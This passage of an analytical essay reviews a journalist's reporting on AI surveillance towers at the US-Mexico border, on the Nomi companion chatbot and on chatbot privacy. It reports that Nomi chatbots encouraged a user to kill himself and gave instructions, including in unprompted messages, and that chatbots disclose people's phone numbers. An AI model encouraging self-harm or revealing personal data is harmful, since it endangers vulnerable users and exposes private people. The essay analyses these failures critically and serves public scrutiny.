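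Deaths within range of a tower prove little by themselves, however. A 7.5-mile radius covers about 177 square miles, and the Border Patrol puts towers where it expects people to cross, so some people would die within that radius even if every tower worked perfectly. The count does not show how many people the towers helped to save, or whether crossing near one is more dangerous than crossing elsewhere.

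Another difficulty is that records often give the date someone found the remains, which may be weeks or years after the person died. A tower installed between the death and the discovery could not have detected that person alive. Checking installation dates removes the clearest errors, but only where the date of death is roughly right.

Earlier research had pointed to a different danger. The Conversation's *Crossing the US-Mexico border is deadlier than ever for migrants* describes studies of where remains were found, which found that towers had pushed people onto more remote and deadlier routes, outside detection range. The 2026 figures are compatible with this, since about a quarter of the mapped deaths were within range of a tower and the rest were not. Towers may drive some people into more dangerous country and may not prevent the deaths of others who pass close by.

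The San Diego analysis gives a better estimate of what a camera could have seen. Times of San Diego counted at least 138 cases since 2022 in which remains lay within range of a tower, many of them in the Otay Mountain Wilderness. MIT Technology Review then used the terrain to estimate whether hills blocked the view, and concluded that a camera would have had a clear line of sight to more than half of the places. The border-wide total of 1,050 could therefore include hundreds of people whom no camera could have seen, although San Diego's steep terrain makes it a poor guide to flatter parts of the border.

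The local article, Perlmutter's *She died at the San Diego border* (2026), follows Graciela Gómez Hernández, a 30-year-old Mexican woman who crossed the border on 14 September 2025. She sent her mother and sister voice messages as she walked, and that afternoon she told them she could not go on. Searchers collected her remains about two weeks later. A General Dynamics tower stood a mile away, and a newer Anduril tower stood 1.4 miles away but on the other side of a hill. Both towers should have been able to find her, judging by their advertised range alone.

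A clear line of sight does not prove that a tower detected the person. The analysis covers only the place where the remains were found, and the person may have reached it by a route hidden from the tower. The camera may also have been pointing elsewhere or out of order. Radar detects movement, so people who have collapsed and most need help may be the hardest for an autonomous tower to notice.

Current and former agents and officials described detection failures. Some said algorithms had mistaken groups of people for cattle and towers had missed crossings altogether. Broken equipment is a separate and better-documented problem. The San Diego Union-Tribune (2026) reports that a leaked internal memo had already exposed faults in the tower system, which a government official blamed on outdated equipment and overdue repairs.

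O'Donnell and Guo open with the case of José Morales Bernal, who crossed into southern New Mexico within range of three Anduril towers on 8 April 2024, the day before his 32nd birthday. Landfill workers noticed him before the Border Patrol did, and hills and distance are unlikely to explain why. He died of exposure, according to an autopsy, 360 feet from the nearest tower.

Agents said they were often stretched too thin to respond to alerts. A death near a tower might mean that the software missed the person, or that it detected them but nobody came. The first failure calls for better detection and the second for more agents or rescue teams. The Border Patrol does not formally investigate what its towers should have detected, so the public has no official count of either failure.

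Anduril replied that Customs and Border Protection (CBP) operates the towers after delivery, and that an incident near a tower does not mean the tower missed anything. The second point is correct, for the reasons above. But the company publicizes successful detections and rescues as achievements of its technology, so it cannot fairly treat every death nearby as a matter for the operator. Hilton Beckham, CBP's assistant commissioner for public affairs, responded with a statement about autonomous surveillance. Detection logs from the days of particular deaths would be much more informative, since they would show whether a tower had raised an alert.

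In October, Brendan Fitzgerald made Perlmutter's piece an editor's pick at Longreads, a site that recommends long articles (*She Died at the San Diego Border*, 2026). No official inquiry or policy change in response to the investigation has come to light. Congress had already directed $6 billion to AI-equipped towers in July 2025. The Government Accountability Office reported in June 2026 that the Border Patrol planned 175 more for $1.4 billion. It expects the total to reach 2,300 by 2034.

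## Companion chatbots, self-harm and privacy

Guo had far fewer records for her report on Nomi than for the border investigation. She worked from one user's screenshots, his correspondence with the company and complaints other users had posted. She has since written about the personal information people share with chatbots and about chatbots disclosing such information.

An AI companion is a chatbot designed to act as a friend, partner or other personal relation. It may use the same kind of language model as a general assistant such as ChatGPT, but the product is different. A Nomi user chooses a type of relationship, personality traits and interests, and can then talk to the same character for months. An optional feature lets the character send messages while the user is away, whereas an assistant mostly waits for a question. The difference is shrinking, because assistants now keep details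 from past conversations and use them to personalise replies, as Yildirim (2026) explains in *AI Chatbots Are Building an ‘Algorithmic Self-Portrait’ of You*.

### The Nomi investigation

Al Nowatzki, a 46-year-old podcaster from Minnesota, performs his conversations with chatbots for an audience. He pushes them into absurd situations, partly to find out where they become dangerous. Guo (2025), in *An AI chatbot told a user how to kill himself*, reports that Nowatzki, who was not at risk of suicide, had been talking to Erin, his Nomi chatbot girlfriend, for five months when an outlandish storyline turned to his own death in late January 2025. The chatbot encouraged him to kill himself and gave instructions.

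Nowatzki wondered whether his storyline or the personality he had chosen had caused the problem. In early February he created another companion, Crystal, with the default settings and talked to it about despair and suicidal thoughts. Within six prompts it had failed in the same way. He had also turned on unprompted messages, and the next day he found two that encouraged him to kill himself.

Guo looked through Nomi's Discord server and found that several other users had reported chatbots bringing up suicide, as far back as 2023. One wrote that the chatbot had backed down when pressed.

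Nowatzki asked Glimpse AI, Nomi's developer, to stop conversations whenever suicide came up, or at least to include the number of the US crisis line, 988, in each reply. A support specialist answered that the company took suicide awareness seriously but did not want to put "any censorship on our AI's language and thoughts". Nowatzki objected that a chatbot has no thoughts to censor, and got no reply. He also lost access to the Discord chat for a week, without explanation.

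Alex Cardinell, Glimpse AI's chief executive, did not answer Guo's detailed questions, but an unnamed representative sent her a more careful defence. The representative wrote that suicide has no simple answers and that blocking words or refusing every sensitive conversation also has "severe consequences". The company preferred to teach the chatbot to listen to and care about the user, though malicious users might still get around its "prosocial instincts".

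This argument has some merit. A person who confides a suicidal thought and gets a canned refusal may feel rejected and stop talking, and a word filter can't distinguish a plea for help from a discussion of a novel. But that is a reason to answer with care, and these chatbots had encouraged suicide. It is also no reason to reject Nowatzki's minimum request, since adding a crisis number to a reply doesn't block anything. Manipulation could plausibly explain Erin's messages, because Nowatzki had made that storyline as strange as he could, but it is a poor explanation for Crystal, which ran on default settings and sent its worst messages while he was away.

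Meetali Jain, who directs the Tech Justice Law Clinic, told Guo that Nomi was using "censorship" to describe ordinary guardrails against harmful content. Jain was also co-counsel in a lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used Character.AI, a much larger companion service. Jonathan May, who has worked on empathetic chatbots at the University of Southern California, called it "irresponsible" to ascribe a self to a model. He pointed to Nomi's marketing, which promised a companion "with memory and a soul".

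May's objection challenges the basis of the company's position. Censorship means suppressing what someone wants to express, but if the chatbot is a product, leaving out a safeguard is a design decision that the company has to defend.

These criticisms come from the people Guo interviewed. She chose which ones to include, and her headline puts "censor" in quotation marks, but her article mostly presents them alongside the screenshots and the company's replies.

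### What one user's tests can establish

Nowatzki showed that the failure could occur and could recur with another character and no elaborate story. His tests were also fairly easy, because he stated his supposed intention openly. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a clinical review, reports that newer chatbots have become much better at answering direct statements about suicide. Indirect hints, which teenagers often use, are harder to recognise.

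The tests involved only two companions and one user who was looking for problems, so they cannot show how often Nomi failed. The Discord complaints don't help much, since nobody knows how many similar conversations went well. The tests also cannot show that such messages cause suicides. Pat Pataranutaporn, who studies chatbots and mental health at the MIT Media Lab, told Guo that a user's psychological state is a big predictor of whether things go badly. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, similarly says that chatbots may not lead the average user to violence but may still influence a few severely vulnerable people.

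Estimating how often chatbots fail requires many conversations under the same conditions. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each. One language model played six characters, from teenagers to an elderly person, who were either thinking about suicide or planning it. Another model flagged harmful behaviour in the chatbots' replies, such as validating a harmful belief or drawing the user away from other people. A single reply could receive several flags.

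The companion apps, Character.AI and Replika, averaged 15.1 flags per conversation, compared with 5.0 for the general assistants. But the assistants differed greatly. Grok 4.3 averaged 12.0 and Claude Sonnet 5 only 1.4, so a product sold as an assistant is not necessarily safe. Without Grok, the assistants' average falls to about 2.7.

The conversations were simulated, and the outside experts checked the definitions of harmful behaviour rather than the model's individual judgements. Liao and colleagues did not test Nomi, so its failure rate is still unknown.

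### Later use of the report

The clearest record of how Guo's article has been used is an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. The entry, *Nomi Chatbots Reportedly Encouraged Suicide, Sexual Violence, Terrorism, and Hate Speech*, lists her article first among five reports. That count overstates the breadth of the evidence, because two of the five are the same article by the researcher Raffaele Ciriello, published by different outlets. The editors also link the entry to a separate allegation from September 2025 that a Nomi companion told an Australian user to stab his father.

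Two months after Guo's article, Ciriello (2025) described the most important follow-up tests in *AI companion chatbots incite sexual violence, self-harm, terrorism*. He extended the criticism well beyond suicide and called for stronger regulation. In a passage that News Arena India reprinted, he says a member of the public prompted his tests by emailing him documentation of harmful content "far beyond what had previously been reported", though he evidently knew of earlier reporting.

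Glimpse AI replied that Nomi was for adults only and that testers might have manipulated it, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. RNZ (2025) reports that Ciriello later told an Australian programme the chatbot had complied with every harmful request and gone further than he asked. He said he had opened the account with a throwaway email address and a false date of birth. If children can do the same, the adults-only rule offers them little protection.

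Other uses of Guo's article were more limited. Futurism retold Nowatzki's story and credited MIT Technology Review. The International Society for Presence Research, whose members study how people respond to technology as if it were a social being, reposted the article with a short comment on the company's language. The OECD's *AI Chatbot Nomi Sparks Harmful Incitement* (2025), an entry in its automated incident monitor, covers self-harm, sexual violence and terrorism, which matches Ciriello's findings better than Guo's.

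Clinicians do not seem to have relied much on Guo's article. Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025) searched academic databases and news coverage from November 2024 to July 2025, a period that includes the article's publication. It names about 30 chatbots but not Nomi, and its section on suicide uses other cases.

No law, bill or regulator's report appears to cite her article either. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *AI Chatbots* (2026) counts around 100 chatbot bills introduced across the United States that year, 16 of which became law. American legislators had many other reasons to act. Liao and colleagues attribute regulators' interest in several countries to prominent cases linking companion chatbots to the deaths of adolescents. Guo's article fits that concern, but there is no sign that it led to any of the rules.

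### What Nomi has changed

The best account of Nomi's safeguards comes from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, which in October 2025 legally required Glimpse AI and three competitors to answer questions. The regulator published the results on 23 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *eSafety Commissioner published interim findings concerning Glimpse.AI (Nomi) compliance* (2026).

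eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* describes July to September 2025, at least five months after Nowatzki's complaint. Nomi still did not direct users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages. Its terms of service did not specifically prohibit using it to generate instructions for suicide. The company had seven staff, none of them dedicated to safety.

Nomi checked users' messages for self-harm on only half of the models behind its service, and not on its own proprietary model. It used keyword blocklists on some image and video models, although its representative had told Guo that simple word blocks were harmful. For conversation, the company said that a properly trained model learns to recognise distress by itself. Nomi no longer recorded error rates for its safety tools, and had never known the rates for some of them.

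After that period, Glimpse AI reported adding a hidden, permanent instruction to every companion to reject encouragement of self-harm. This is the most relevant change, and it is odd because the company had refused to censor its chatbots. It is weaker than the hard stop Nowatzki wanted, because a language model can fail to follow an instruction, and a separate filter would still be needed to catch the resulting reply. eSafety did not test any of the companies' claims, and no independent test of Nomi since the change is known.

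The company also promised further age checks. eSafety presents the improvements as following its own notices, so the regulator has a stronger claim to credit for them than Guo does. Australian codes that took full effect in March 2026 now require companion chatbots to offer crisis information, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million for breaching a direction to comply.

### The exchange with Melissa Heikkilä

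Guo gave her own opinions in *Chatbot companions and the future of our privacy*, a written exchange with Melissa Heikkilä of the Financial Times. MIT Technology Review and the Financial Times published it in November 2025 as part of a joint series on AI.

Guo's argument starts with the appeal of companion chatbots, with which people share their routines, private thoughts and questions they would be embarrassed to ask another person. The more they disclose, the better the chatbot can hold their attention, which leads them to disclose more. The company can use these intimate conversations to improve its models. Guo cited the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had described this loop as a commercial advantage.

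Advertisers want such information too. Guo cited Meta's plans to use conversations with its AI for advertising, and research by the security company Surfshark, which found that four of five companion apps collected data that could be used for tracking. She concluded that the privacy risk is part of how companions work. New laws in New York and California, she noted, dealt with safety but not privacy. She left open whether a companion could both benefit its users and protect their data.

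Heikkilä, who had earlier covered AI for MIT Technology Review, agreed and thought chatbots posed a worse privacy problem than social media. A conversation with a chatbot feels private because no friend or relative will see it, but the company can. She also worried about chatbots that flatter people to keep them talking, and about default settings that let companies train on conversations unless users opt out.

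Later evidence supports much of this. ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) reports that many AI companies say they train their models on users' conversations. Even an app that stays out of advertising can make commercial use of what people confide. Nomi was the only app in Surfshark's sample that did not declare tracking data, but eSafety found that it used conversations, both individually and collectively, to fine-tune its models.

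Guo was also largely right about the law. IAPP's *We need to talk about chatbot privacy* notes that dozens of state bills deal with chatbot safety, but privacy provisions are less common.

The evidence about advertising is weaker. An app that collects a device identifier can help advertisers build a profile, but that does not mean it sells the text of conversations.

Heikkilä agreed with Guo and did not raise the strongest objection, which is that companions require intimate data but not the commercial uses of it that worry Guo. In the law article *Stealing Hearts, and Data*, Browning accepts that personalisation needs data and locates the danger in poor management and insecure storage. A companion cannot ask after a user's sick mother unless her illness is recorded somewhere, and many users want it to remember. But the company doesn't have to train future models on that fact or use it to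 sell advertising. It could charge a subscription, keep the memory for that user alone and delete it on request. On this view, regulators could restrict the commercial uses without banning companions. Guo's argument still explains why companies have little reason to restrict themselves.

The legal gap is also smaller in Europe. SAICC's *Companionship without privacy* argues that EU data protection rules already apply to companion apps and that most of the apps break them, which would make enforcement the problem there.

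### Chatbots and other people's phone numbers

In May 2026 Guo reported on a privacy problem that can affect people who have never confided in a chatbot. Her article, "AI chatbots are giving out people's real phone numbers", covered research by Yael Eiger, Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva into how chatbots can be used to find personal information. The research was still under way, according to the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People’s Real Phone Numbers* (2026).

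Gizmodo's follow-up, *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026), reports that the writer's details came up but were both out of date. It also points out that American cities once delivered a book of nearly everyone's numbers and addresses to every home, so a phone number is not always a secret. But people could ask for an unlisted number, and it is much less clear whom to ask when a chatbot has the number. If the number came from training data, possibly a collection like CommonPool, the company might have to filter the chatbot's replies. If the chatbot found it through a web search, the original page would also need to change.
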